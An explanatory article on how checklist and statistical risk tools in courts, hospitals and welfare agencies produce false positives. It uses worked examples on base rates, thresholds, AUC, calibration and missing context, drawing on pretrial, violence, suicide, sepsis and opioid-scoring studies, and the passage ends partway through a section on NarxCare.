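# Algorithmic risk indicators that miss context: false positives, unexplained indicators and the limits of checklist-based prediction

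## How risk indicator tools work and how their errors are counted

Risk indicator tools are checklists and statistical models that courts, police forces, hospitals, schools and welfare agencies use to identify the people or cases most likely to involve a particular harm. The harm may be in the future, such as a missed court date or a violent assault, or it may already exist but be hidden, such as child abuse or a malignant tumour. Risk indicators are recorded facts that the tool treats as signs of the harm, such as a previous arrest or the diameter of a growth. The tool combines them into a risk score, and staff treat high-scoring cases differently from the rest. All such tools flag some people or cases that turn out not to involve the harm and miss others that do.

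American courts and prisons have assessed risk since at least the 1930s, and for decades they relied mainly on the opinion of a psychologist or probation officer, according to *Risk Assessment*, a guide from the criminal justice news site The Appeal. Risk assessment tools have since spread to nearly every US state and to the federal system. In Britain, national guidelines have told doctors to use a heart-disease formula called QRISK2 to decide who should get statins, with the threshold set at a 10% risk over ten years (Pate, Emsley and colleagues, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, 2019). Child protection has moved more slowly, and most American agencies still fill in manual forms. In *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) argues that they should switch to models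 that score a case automatically from records already on file. ACF has awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to try such models.

Institutions adopt these tools partly to cope with volume. *Recognize* (Brodsky, 2026), an advocacy report in favour of the models, describes hotline workers who must judge a report of abuse quickly while the family's history is scattered across several databases. Institutions also want more consistent decisions. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) studied 165,000 nonviolent cases from one large American city and found that some judges released more than 90% of defendants without bail while others released about half, so release depended a good deal on the judge. Many institutions also distrust unaided judgment, with some justification. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, a meta-analysis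 of 31 studies, found that tools' total scores predicted offending better than unstructured judgment did.

### From a record to a flag

Police have arrested Dana, an invented 24-year-old defendant, for shoplifting. The judge wants to know whether she will come back for her hearing if released. A pretrial officer uses her file to answer three questions: whether she has missed a court date before (yes, once), whether she is under 26 (yes), and whether she has another charge pending (no). Each yes becomes a 1 and each no a 0. The file does not record why Dana missed the earlier date. Context here means facts of this kind, which change what an indicator means in a given case but which the tool does not record.

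The next step is to weight the answers. Many tools use logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best fit past cases with known outcomes. It works with odds. If p is the probability that a defendant misses court, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the formula sets the logarithm of the odds equal to a weighted sum of the indicators:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.5 + 1.2 × (missed a date before) + 0.6 × (under 26) + 0.5 × (other charge pending)

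The tool uses the logarithm of the odds because a weighted sum can be any number, positive or negative, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. Log-odds can also take any value, and converting them back always gives a valid probability. Dana's sum is −2.5 + 1.2 + 0.6 = −0.7, which corresponds to odds of about 0.50, or one to two, and a probability of 33%. A defendant with no indicators would get 8%, and one with all three would get 45%.

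A previous missed court date multiplies every defendant's odds by about 3.3 (the exponential of 1.2), but its effect on the probability varies. It raises the probability from 8% to 21% for an older defendant with no pending charge, and from 20% to 45% for a young defendant with one.

Finally, the officer compares the score with a threshold, the level above which the tool flags a case. This court has set it at 25%. Dana's score is higher, so the tool flags the case, the officer recommends bail, and the judge decides.

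The 25% threshold reflects how many needless interventions someone will tolerate for each useful one, so statistics alone cannot determine it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, apply this arithmetic to ovarian tumours. Surgeons who operate aggressively whenever the risk of cancer reaches 10% accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% (nineteen to one) to 40% (three to two). By the same arithmetic, Dana's court accepts up to three needless bail orders for each one imposed on somebody who would have missed court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of risk tools in criminal justice, call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical.

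Judges often see only a risk category, not the probability behind it. The Pretrial Risk Assessment in US federal courts sorts defendants into five levels. According to The Appeal, fewer than 20% of people in the highest level violate their release by picking up a new charge, but a reader could easily take level five to mean a risk of 80% or more.

### Four kinds of tool

An assessor has to choose the indicators, measure them, combine them and reach a final estimate. *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (Skeem and Monahan, 2011) classifies tools by how many of these four steps follow fixed rules. Purely clinical judgment uses fixed rules for none of them.

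The unweighted checklist is the simplest tool to score, since every tick counts the same. British police and support workers use one called DASH with victims of domestic abuse. According to SafeLives' *DASH resources*, a case with 14 or more "yes" ticks normally goes to a meeting where several agencies plan the victim's protection, though a worker with serious concerns can refer a case that scores lower. Counting ticks makes the result sensitive to how people fill in the form. The Star's *Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool* (2025) reports that, after one killing, the police watchdog for England and Wales criticised the "don't know" option because an officer who ticks it may miss a potential "yes" and therefore a referral.

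Dana's tool is a statistical formula with fixed weights. The best-known real example in American bail courts is the Public Safety Assessment. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), it uses nine facts, including age, pending charges and earlier failures to appear, to predict missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests. Staff add up points for each fact and convert the totals to 1-to-6 scales for missed court dates and new arrests, and to a yes-or-no flag for violence. According to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019), the points are rounded odds ratios from logistic regression. An odds ratio is the factor by which an indicator multiplies the odds of the predicted outcome. Dana's three indicators have odds ratios of 3.3, 1.8 and 1.6, which would round to 3, 2 and 2 points. Adding these points gives only a rough result, because odds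 ratios should be multiplied.

Rough scoring may work nearly as well as a more complex model. Jung and colleagues fitted a logistic model to two facts, age and previous missed dates, then rescaled and rounded the weights into a small points table. Dana would score 6 for her age and 6 for her missed date, a total of 12, which is above their illustrative cut-off of 10.5. The table performed almost identically to a machine-learned model with 64 inputs.

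That rival was a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases through a series of splits. In a machine-learned model like this, nobody specifies in advance how the indicators combine. If a missed date mattered a great deal for young defendants and hardly at all for old ones, the software could pick that up from the data, but Dana's formula would reflect it only if someone had written the combination in. Courts seldom use machine-learned models. In crime prediction, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found a single clear case, at Pennsylvania's parole board, and report mixed evidence on whether machine learning beats the older methods. Their explanation is that criminal justice data consist of a few simple facts, with little hidden structure for a flexible model to find.

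In structured professional judgment, a trained person works through a set list of factors but reaches the conclusion without a formula. Clinicians using the HCR-20 to assess violence risk score each factor 0, 1 or 2, but its manual warns against simply adding up the scores because one factor can be enough for a rating of high risk. The newer domestic abuse tool from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, works the same way. An officer asks the victim 18 questions and then judges the risk to be standard, medium or high.

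### Flags and outcomes

Suppose the court applies Dana's formula to 1,000 defendants and, as an experiment, releases all of them without bail. Normally it could not check the formula this way, because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have turned up. If 150 of them miss court, the base rate, or how common the harm is in the group, is 15%.

| | Missed court | Came to court | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
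| Flagged | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The 130 people the tool flagged who came to court are false positives. The 80 people it did not flag who failed to come are false negatives.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the tool flags (130 out of 850, or 15%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly (70 out of 200, or 35%). People often confuse the two. Someone who hears that a tool has a 15% false positive rate may conclude that 85% of its flags are correct, when in this table 65% of them are wrong. The false positive rate matters to a defendant who intends to come to court and wonders how likely the tool is to flag her anyway, while a judge who has already seen a flag needs the positive predictive value. Van Calster and colleagues explain the difference in terms of time.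 Calculating a rate that starts from the outcome means working backward from something nobody knew when the prediction was made, while calculating predictive value means working forward from the flag.

A high false positive rate does not always mean a low predictive value. At the 10% threshold, the ovarian tumour model that Van Calster and colleagues examined flagged 578 of 894 women, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had cancer. Its false positive rate was 36%, more than twice that of Dana's formula, but 72% of its flags were correct. That share was high partly because nearly half of the 894 women had cancer, and predictive value falls as the harm gets rarer.

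This distinction was central to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Its maker replied that Black and white defendants with high scores were about equally likely to be rearrested. The two sides were answering different questions about the same scores, and The Appeal describes both positions.

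Overall accuracy, the share of all cases a tool gets right, is a poor guide to how useful the tool is. Dana's formula is right in 790 of 1,000 cases, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be right in 850.

### AUC, calibration and the single case

All of these figures change when the court moves its threshold, so researchers usually report a measure that does not depend on the threshold, the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who missed court has a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who appeared. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. One systematic review of six pretrial tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found values between 0.64 and 0.73.

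Violence risk tools have similar accuracy, seemingly whatever their design. A meta-analysis of nine of them found AUCs between 0.65 and 0.71. Skeem and Monahan also describe an experiment in which researchers pooled the items from four established instruments and drew from them at random to make four new ones. The new instruments predicted offending as well as the originals. The most likely explanation is that the items all measure the same few things, such as criminal history and substance abuse, so it hardly matters which of them a tool includes.

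AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every probability by 100 would not change the AUC, even though the probabilities would then be far too low. Calibration measures whether predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 33 of every 100 defendants with a score of 33% miss court. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The ovarian tumour model had an excellent AUC of 0.91, but 23% more of the women had cancer than its probabilities implied. In criminal justice, few validation studies (tests of a tool's predictions against known outcomes) report calibration.

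Neither measure shows how far to trust one person's estimate. Dana's 33% is the estimated rate among people with the same three answers. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) show that models that perform well across a population can give the same person very different estimates. They built 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk, which all used the same six indicators but differed in such things as the statistical method, how the tumour was measured and which hospital supplied the data. They ran every model on the same 100 patients. The average AUC was above 0.9, yet even when the models were built from 10,000 patients' data, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points for one patient. Cancer was common in this group, which widens the spread. Pate and colleagues,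 who also changed the indicators, found something similar for heart disease, where the harm is rarer. Women given a risk of 9 to 10% by a model with QRISK2's indicators got anything from 4.4% to 16.3% from a fuller model that discriminated about equally well. The threshold for statins is in the middle of that range.

Barreñada and colleagues do not conclude that doctors should drop such models, which can improve decisions on average even when individual estimates are unreliable. Some forensic psychologists have been harsher. In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke called individual predictions of violence "virtually meaningless". Skeem and Monahan answer with a thought experiment from Grove and Meehl, in which a prisoner must play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. The odds should matter to him even though he will pull the trigger only once.

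A judge is better off knowing that a third of people with Dana's answers miss court than knowing nothing. But that 33% depends on which three questions the officer asked. A fourth question, about why she missed the earlier date, would put her in a different group with a different rate.

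## Why most flags are wrong when the outcome is rare

In Dana's court, 15% of defendants missed their hearing, and 65% of the tool's flags were wrong. Many agencies screen for something much rarer, such as suicide or the death of a child. Even a tool far more accurate than Dana's will usually be wrong when it flags someone for these outcomes, because there are so many harmless cases that flagging a small share of them produces more flags than all the harmful cases combined.

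Suppose an agency screens 100,000 people, and the harm is present in 1% of them, or 1,000. Its tool flags 80% of the harmful cases (its sensitivity) and 10% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). The tool therefore flags 800 people correctly and 9,900 of the other 99,000 incorrectly. Only about 7.5% of the 10,700 flags are right.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any base rate:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

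The numerator is the share of all people whom the tool flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share it flags wrongly. The second row of the table shows the same tool used on a group in which the harm is common. The third row goes back to the first group and shows how few false alarms the tool would have to raise for half its flags to be right.

| Base rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
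|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 800 | 9,900 | 7.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 16,000 | 8,000 | 67% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 800 | about 800 | 50% |

To get from the first row to the third, the developers would have to eliminate more than nine in ten false alarms without missing any more cases.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 8 for this tool. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by that number, so odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99, a probability of 7.5%, and odds of 1 to 4 become 8 to 4, a probability of 67%. The flag is equally strong evidence in both groups, but harm was much less likely in the first group before the flag.

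The psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen made this argument about psychological tests in 1955, in *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores*. They warned that when a condition is rare, a moderately good test can lead to more wrong decisions than assuming that nobody has the condition. As with Dana's formula, flagging nobody would produce fewer errors than using the tool in the first row (1,000 against 10,100). But this count treats a false alarm as being as bad as a missed case, and few agencies would accept that.

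### Setting the threshold by the costs

Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, in any common unit. If a person's probability of harm is p, flagging them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p. Leaving them alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

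If a missed case is three times as bad as a false alarm, this rule gives the 25% threshold used in Dana's court. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. The rule works only if the tool's probabilities are well calibrated. The threshold is the probability for a borderline case, and most people above it are well above it, so Dana's court can have a threshold of 25% and a positive predictive value of 35%.

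The threshold depends on whose losses the formula counts. Suppose a missed case of child abuse is nine times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, so the threshold should be 10%. If the family bears nine-tenths of the burden of the investigation and the agency counts only its own share, C_FP shrinks from 1 to 0.1 and the threshold drops to about 1%. An agency that bore none of the burden would set the threshold at zero and flag everybody, or as many people as its staff could handle. This can happen without anyone at the agency being careless or unkind. The threshold can also end up too high, as when a hospital pays for the beds but somebody else lives with the consequences of an early discharge.

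Political pressure can reinforce the incentive created by the agency's own costs. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviews tools for patients leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. It suggests that tools that miss few dangerous patients could attract more political support, while tools that raise few false alarms might best protect patients' rights.

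### What a good AUC leaves out

Developers tend to choose a model by its AUC and then set the threshold. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) argues that this order hides a policy question about how to weigh false positives against false negatives behind what looks like a technical result.

The AUC does not show how many flags will be wrong when harm is rare, because it compares one harmful case with one harmless case, however many there are of each. The imaginary tool above has the same AUC at a base rate of 1% as at 20%. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, that AUC is about 0.93, far higher than violence risk tools achieve. Under the same assumption, a tool with a more typical AUC of 0.70 would have to flag 54% of harmless people to catch 80% of the harmful cases. At a 1% base rate, 1.5% of its flags would be right.

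A higher AUC does not guarantee fewer errors at the threshold an agency uses, either. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues construct two tools that each rank the same ten people, five of them harmful cases, and flag the top five. One has an AUC of 0.84 and classifies six people correctly. The other has an AUC of only 0.64 but classifies eight correctly. It ranks one harmful case last and one harmless case first, which lowers its AUC sharply but causes only two errors at this threshold.

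Their main real example is PATTERN, which the US Department of Justice uses to sort federal prisoners into four levels of risk. The level affects whether a prisoner can put credits towards earlier release. The department's 2019 development report relied mainly on the AUC and described PATTERN as "15% more predictive" than other tools because its AUCs were roughly 15% higher than the average for those tools. The department has since changed the cut-offs between the levels several times, partly to reduce racial disparities. Each change altered who counted as high risk but could not have altered the AUC of the underlying scores. The department has also since acknowledged that the AUC gives no information about the accuracy of PATTERN's high-risk category.

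The AUC can still be useful to an agency that can help only the 500 neediest families, since that agency may care mostly about ranking. But the agency can't use the AUC to work out how many of the 500 will turn out to have needed help.

### Violence

*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples, with 24,827 people in total, to find out how often violence risk tools are right. Of those whom the tools judged to be at moderate or high risk of sexual offending, 23% went on to commit a sexual offence. For offending of any kind the figure was 52%, according to *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*, the National Elf Service's summary of the research for clinicians. Sexual reoffending is much rarer than reoffending in general, which probably explains a good part of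 the gap, although the tools differ too.

Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools identified low-risk people accurately, but that the evidence did not support using them as "sole determinants of detention, sentencing, and release". The first finding is less impressive than it sounds because, when harm is rare, nearly every prediction that someone is safe is correct. In the 1% example, 99.8% of the people the tool doesn't flag are harmless, compared with 99% of people picked at random.

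Many validation studies do not report how many of the people rated high risk became violent. Singh, Fazel and colleagues collected these rates for nine widely used tools in *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, but had to ask other researchers for unpublished ones. Reporting had hardly improved by 2023. Ogonah and colleagues found 50 studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals, covering 36 tools and 10,460 people, and 41 of the studies reported only an AUC. For violent reoffending, the pooled AUCs of the four tools with enough data ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. The reviewers rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias.

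Nine studies reported error rates for violent reoffending. The tools identified between 33% and 80% of the patients who reoffended and flagged between 15% and 45% of those who did not. Between 30% and 74% of the flags were correct. About 12% of such patients receive a new conviction for violence within two years. At that base rate, a tool that combined the best sensitivity in any of the nine studies with the best false positive rate would be correct in 42% of its flags. Even with those error rates, reaching 74% would require at least a third of the sample to reoffend. Follow-up periods in the wider set of studies ran from three months to 16 years, and a long follow-up raises the base rate. A figure of 74% from a study with a long follow-up would mislead a hospital assessing risk over the next two years.

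The tools can look worse than they are because staff supervise high-risk patients more closely and may prevent some of the violence that the tools predicted. Ogonah and colleagues point out that a patient whose violence was prevented looks the same in the data as a false positive.

### Suicide and self-harm

Researchers hoped that machine learning would predict suicide better than the old checklists, which most clinical guidelines already advise against using to decide who gets treatment. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies. The studies drew on 35 million records, mostly from hospitals, insurers and national registries, and included 249,000 suicides and episodes of self-harm.

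The most trustworthy results come from cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients. In these studies, the suicide models flagged 45% of the people who died by suicide and 5% of everyone else. The self-harm models flagged 46% of the people who needed hospital treatment for self-harm and 5% of everyone else. Those false positive rates are half the 10% in the imaginary example, but only 6% of the suicide flags and 17% of the self-harm flags were right. The models had classed more than half of the people who died or harmed themselves as low risk. Spittal and colleagues found the models no more accurate than traditional scales. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, so even these figures may overstate the models' accuracy.

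Some of the individual studies report predictive values above 80%. Most of these used a case-control design, in which the researchers set the base rate by choosing how many people with and without the outcome to include. Cansel and colleagues (2023), for instance, tried to identify suicidal patients from their blood counts. They compared people who had come to a Turkish emergency department after a suicide attempt with healthy volunteers, and 84% of the model's flags were right. But 45% of the 218 people in the study had attempted suicide. At 2.1%, the yearly rate of self-harm in the pooled cohort studies, about 12% of the same model's flags would be right.

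Spittal and colleagues also calculated how a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the pooled results, would perform in different groups over a year. The last column shows the result for a ratio of 50, far higher than the pooled results.

| Outcome and group | Base rate | Flags right, ratio of 10 | Flags right, ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
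| Suicide, after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20% |
| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Self-harm, after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% | 78% |
| Self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 91% |

The more promising results in the bottom rows cover a whole year, but staff discharging a patient are more concerned with the next few days or weeks. In the four weeks after leaving a psychiatric hospital, 2.1% of people harm themselves, compared with 6.5% over the year. At that lower rate, only 30% of a model's flags would be correct even with a ratio of 20. Developers can raise the ratio by flagging only the most extreme scores, but the model then misses even more of the people who go on to harm themselves.

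A model can concentrate risk well and still be wrong in nearly all its flags. Simon and colleagues (2018), whose study is in the meta-analysis, used records of American mental health outpatients. The 5% of records with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides in the following 90 days, nearly ten times as many as a random 5% would. Yet suicide followed only 0.3% of those flagged records.

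### Sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital records software in the US, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model by the time outside researchers published a large test of it.

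*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Patients developed sepsis in 12% of the stays with an alert, compared with 7% of all stays. Clinicians were already treating many of the patients it correctly flagged. Only 183 of the 6,971 stays with an alert involved a patient who had sepsis and did not receive timely antibiotics.

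The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. AI as Normal Technology's *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* points out that the model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could get credit for "predicting" sepsis in patients whom doctors were already treating.

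Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible machine-learned model, fixes some of the earlier faults and lets each hospital retrain the model on its own patients. Three validations appeared in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version in live use at four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it silently, with the scores hidden from clinicians, at Mass General Brigham in New England. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) also tested it silently, at three hospitals in the Boston area, without retraining it first.

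| Validation | Version | Hospital visits | Sepsis rate | AUC | Cases caught | Flags right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | 38,455 | 7% | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2 | 227,091 | 1.8–6.4% | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | 31,951 | 3.3% | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

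The new version is better than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both on the same patients, with thresholds that caught 60% of cases, and found that 7% to 14% of the old version's flags were right, compared with 13% to 26% of the new version's. But most flags are still wrong, even though the AUC has risen from poor to excellent. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which more than half of the flags were right.

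The AUC does not account for how common the outcome is, so a higher AUC does not always mean that a larger share of flags are right. Of the four health systems, MetroHealth in Cleveland had an AUC of 0.92 and Oregon Health & Science University had 0.85, yet 20% of the model's flags were right in Cleveland, compared with 26% in Oregon. The model raised false alarms for only 4% of visits without sepsis in Cleveland, compared with 12% in Oregon, but sepsis was less than a third as common in Cleveland, so a smaller share of its flags were right.

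All these figures count each hospital visit once, but staff may see many alerts during a single visit. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also tested the model hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from six to 24. They argue that counting by visit makes the model look better than it is, because it ignores false alarms more than eight hours before onset in patients who develop sepsis. When Wong, Currey and colleagues judged individual scores over 12 hours, the AUC fell much less, to between 0.75 and 0.85, possibly because their hospitals had retrained the model. Staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours.

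### When many false alarms are acceptable

Defenders of these tools reply that a missed case may be fatal, while a false alarm may do very little harm. A nurse who checks on eight patients to find one with sepsis has not wasted time. The cost formula supports this reply, within limits.

In the 1% example, the agency raises 9,900 false alarms to catch 800 cases, or about 12 for each case. Using the tool is better than doing nothing if the benefit of catching a case is more than about 12 times the burden of a false alarm. But the agency could also respond to all 100,000 people. Compared with that, the tool spares 89,100 harmless people a response and misses 200 cases, or one for every 446 people spared. If catching a case is worth more than about 446 false alarms, responding to everyone is better. The tool is therefore the best of the three options only when catching a case is worth between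 about 12 and 446 false alarms.

The dispute over suicide prediction is largely about that upper limit. Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation in which follow-up contact could be cost-effective if a model caught at least 17% of cases while flagging 5% of everyone else. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the model would have to catch 36%. The pooled models roughly meet both thresholds. Spittal and colleagues still oppose using them, because most of the people who go on to harm themselves would score too low to get help that might have worked. They want every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm to have an assessment of their needs and effective aftercare. Their argument is persuasive for that group, which is fairly small and at high risk. It is harder to apply to millions of mental health outpatients, because no service could follow up all of them and services may have to choose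 between a poor ranking and none.

Catching a case is also only as valuable as the harm that the response prevents, which may be much less than the harm itself. In the model by Simon and colleagues, 0.3% of flags were correct, or about one in 330. If phoning each flagged patient prevented one in ten of the suicides that would otherwise occur, a clinic would need to make about 3,300 calls to save one life. Many health services would consider that worthwhile, but none would admit 3,300 people to a psychiatric ward for the same result.

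For sepsis, the benefit is still uncertain. Dutta and colleagues found that the new model had a net benefit only where a false alarm is far less harmful than a missed case. They know of one study suggesting that an alert based on Epic's model saved lives. The odds of dying from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced the alert, but that may be because staff were looking harder for sepsis and diagnosing milder cases.

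False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate, which a formula with a fixed C_FP doesn't capture. The first unnecessary alert of a shift takes a minute of a nurse's time, but after twenty she may start dismissing alerts unread. Tuttle and colleagues doubt that clinicians could keep up with 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals can limit the harm by choosing a lighter response. Wong, Currey and colleagues count four to eight patients for each case of sepsis if a hospital used alerts to put patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay.

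The reply is weakest where a flag leads to detention, a criminal investigation or the removal of a child, because these seriously harm the person flagged even if they do not harm the agency. It can also stop being true after a tool is in use. If an agency sets its threshold when a flag leads to a phone call, and later starts sending investigators instead, C_FP rises and the old threshold is too low.

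## What happens when facts that explain an indicator are missing

A tool's positive predictive value is an average over everyone it flags. Some of those people are far more likely than average to be harmful cases and others far less likely, and the tool often does not record the fact that separates them.

Take an invented pharmacy tool that looks for patients likely to misuse opioids, a family of strong and addictive painkillers. Its threshold is 5%, and it flags 1,000 patients because each of them has prescriptions from many different doctors. For 800 of them, the chance of misuse is 10%. The other 200 have cancer and see many doctors because their treatment takes a surgeon, an oncologist and a pain specialist. Their chance of misuse is 1%. The tool has no field for diagnoses, so it gives all 1,000 patients the same estimate:

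0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%

Every risk tool averages in this way, whatever its design. The risk it estimates for a given set of indicators is

P(harm | indicators) = Σ P(harm | indicators, circumstance) × P(circumstance | indicators)

where the sum runs over all the circumstances that the tool does not record. Each circumstance counts in proportion to how common it is among people with the same indicators.

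The 8.2% prediction is perfectly calibrated for the group, since 82 of the 1,000 patients will misuse opioids (2 of the 200 with cancer and 80 of the other 800). But no individual patient has a risk of 8.2%. For the cancer patients, the figure is about eight times their actual risk of 1%, and for everyone else it is nearly a fifth below their actual risk of 10%.

If the tool recorded cancer, it would not flag those 200 patients, which would spare 198 people who don't misuse the drugs and miss two who do. With a threshold of 9%, a tool without cancer data would make the opposite error and flag nobody, although 800 patients have a risk above the threshold.

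To expose the problem, a validation study would have to record who had cancer as well as compare predictions with outcomes. The average also depends on the mix of patients. At a pharmacy next to a cancer hospital, 800 of the 1,000 patients might have cancer. Only 28 of the 1,000 would then misuse opioids, but the tool would still predict 82.

A missing fact matters only if it changes the risk among people who share the same indicators. For example, the tool doesn't record blood groups, but this harms nobody because blood group doesn't change that risk.

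### The broken leg

In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to inferring one person's chances from a group's rate. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so, because his chances depend on the pattern of his own life. The example of the cancer patients shows where Allport was right. But his objection would also rule out their 1% figure, which is itself an average over people who differ in other ways, and a doctor who refused to use any average would have very little on which to base a judgment.

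In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Nobody would stick with that prediction after the family doctor mentioned that the professor had just broken his leg, a fact the formula doesn't include.

Developers can't easily build rare facts, such as a broken leg, into a formula, because they need past cases to estimate a weight for each one. A fact that occurs once in 10,000 cases will appear about ten times in a file of 100,000, which is too few for an estimate, and there are a great many such facts. A person who hears that someone has broken a leg doesn't need past cases to predict whether they will go to the cinema, because the fracture is certain and its effect is obvious.

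Meehl thought people see broken legs too often, so he did not conclude that they should override a formula whenever they know something extra. Suppose the professor goes to the cinema on 90% of ordinary evenings, and on 10 evenings in 1,000 he has a broken leg and stays in. A formula that always predicts the cinema is wrong on 109 evenings, the 10 with the broken leg and 99 others. A friend who spots every broken leg avoids 10 of those errors. But if she also expects him to stay at home on 50 ordinary evenings, because he looks tired or it is raining, she is wrong on 45 of them, where the formula would have been wrong on 5, and her total rises to 139. She beats the formula only if she wrongly makes an exception of no more than 12 ordinary evenings for every ten broken legs she spots. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reported that clinicians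 who were free to override the formula did find too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones.

Pretrial officers who correct for context only by lowering estimates will make them too low overall. Suppose Dana tells the officer that she missed her earlier court date because she was in hospital, and the officer changes that answer from 1 to 0. Her estimate falls from 33% to 13%, well below the court's threshold. That may be right for Dana, but the weight on a missed date is an average over defendants with good excuses and defendants with none, so an otherwise similar defendant with no excuse should have an estimate above 33%. In the pharmacy, moving the cancer patients to 1% and leaving the others at 8.2% would also give too low a total, predicting about 68 cases of misuse when there are 82.

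### Prescriptions without a reason

A fact that explains an indicator can go missing in four ways. Often nobody records it, as with the reason for Dana's missed date. A caseworker may record it only in prose, which a tool built on checkboxes and numbers cannot use. A database may hold an event without the reason for it, such as a prescription without the illness. And a person's record may contain events that belong to somebody else.

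Missing reasons and misplaced records both occur in NarxCare, which scores American patients on their prescriptions for opioids, sedatives and stimulants. It gets the prescription records from state databases called prescription drug monitoring programs, which most states require doctors and pharmacists to check before supplying these drugs. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use NarxCare.

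The scores run from 000 to 999. The Florida Department of Health's *About NarxCare* explains that each type of drug has its own score, which rises with the number of prescribers and pharmacies, the dose and the overlap between prescriptions. Another score, the Overdose Risk Score, comes from a logistic regression on ten inputs, all from the state database. About 90% of patients have an Overdose Risk Score below 400.

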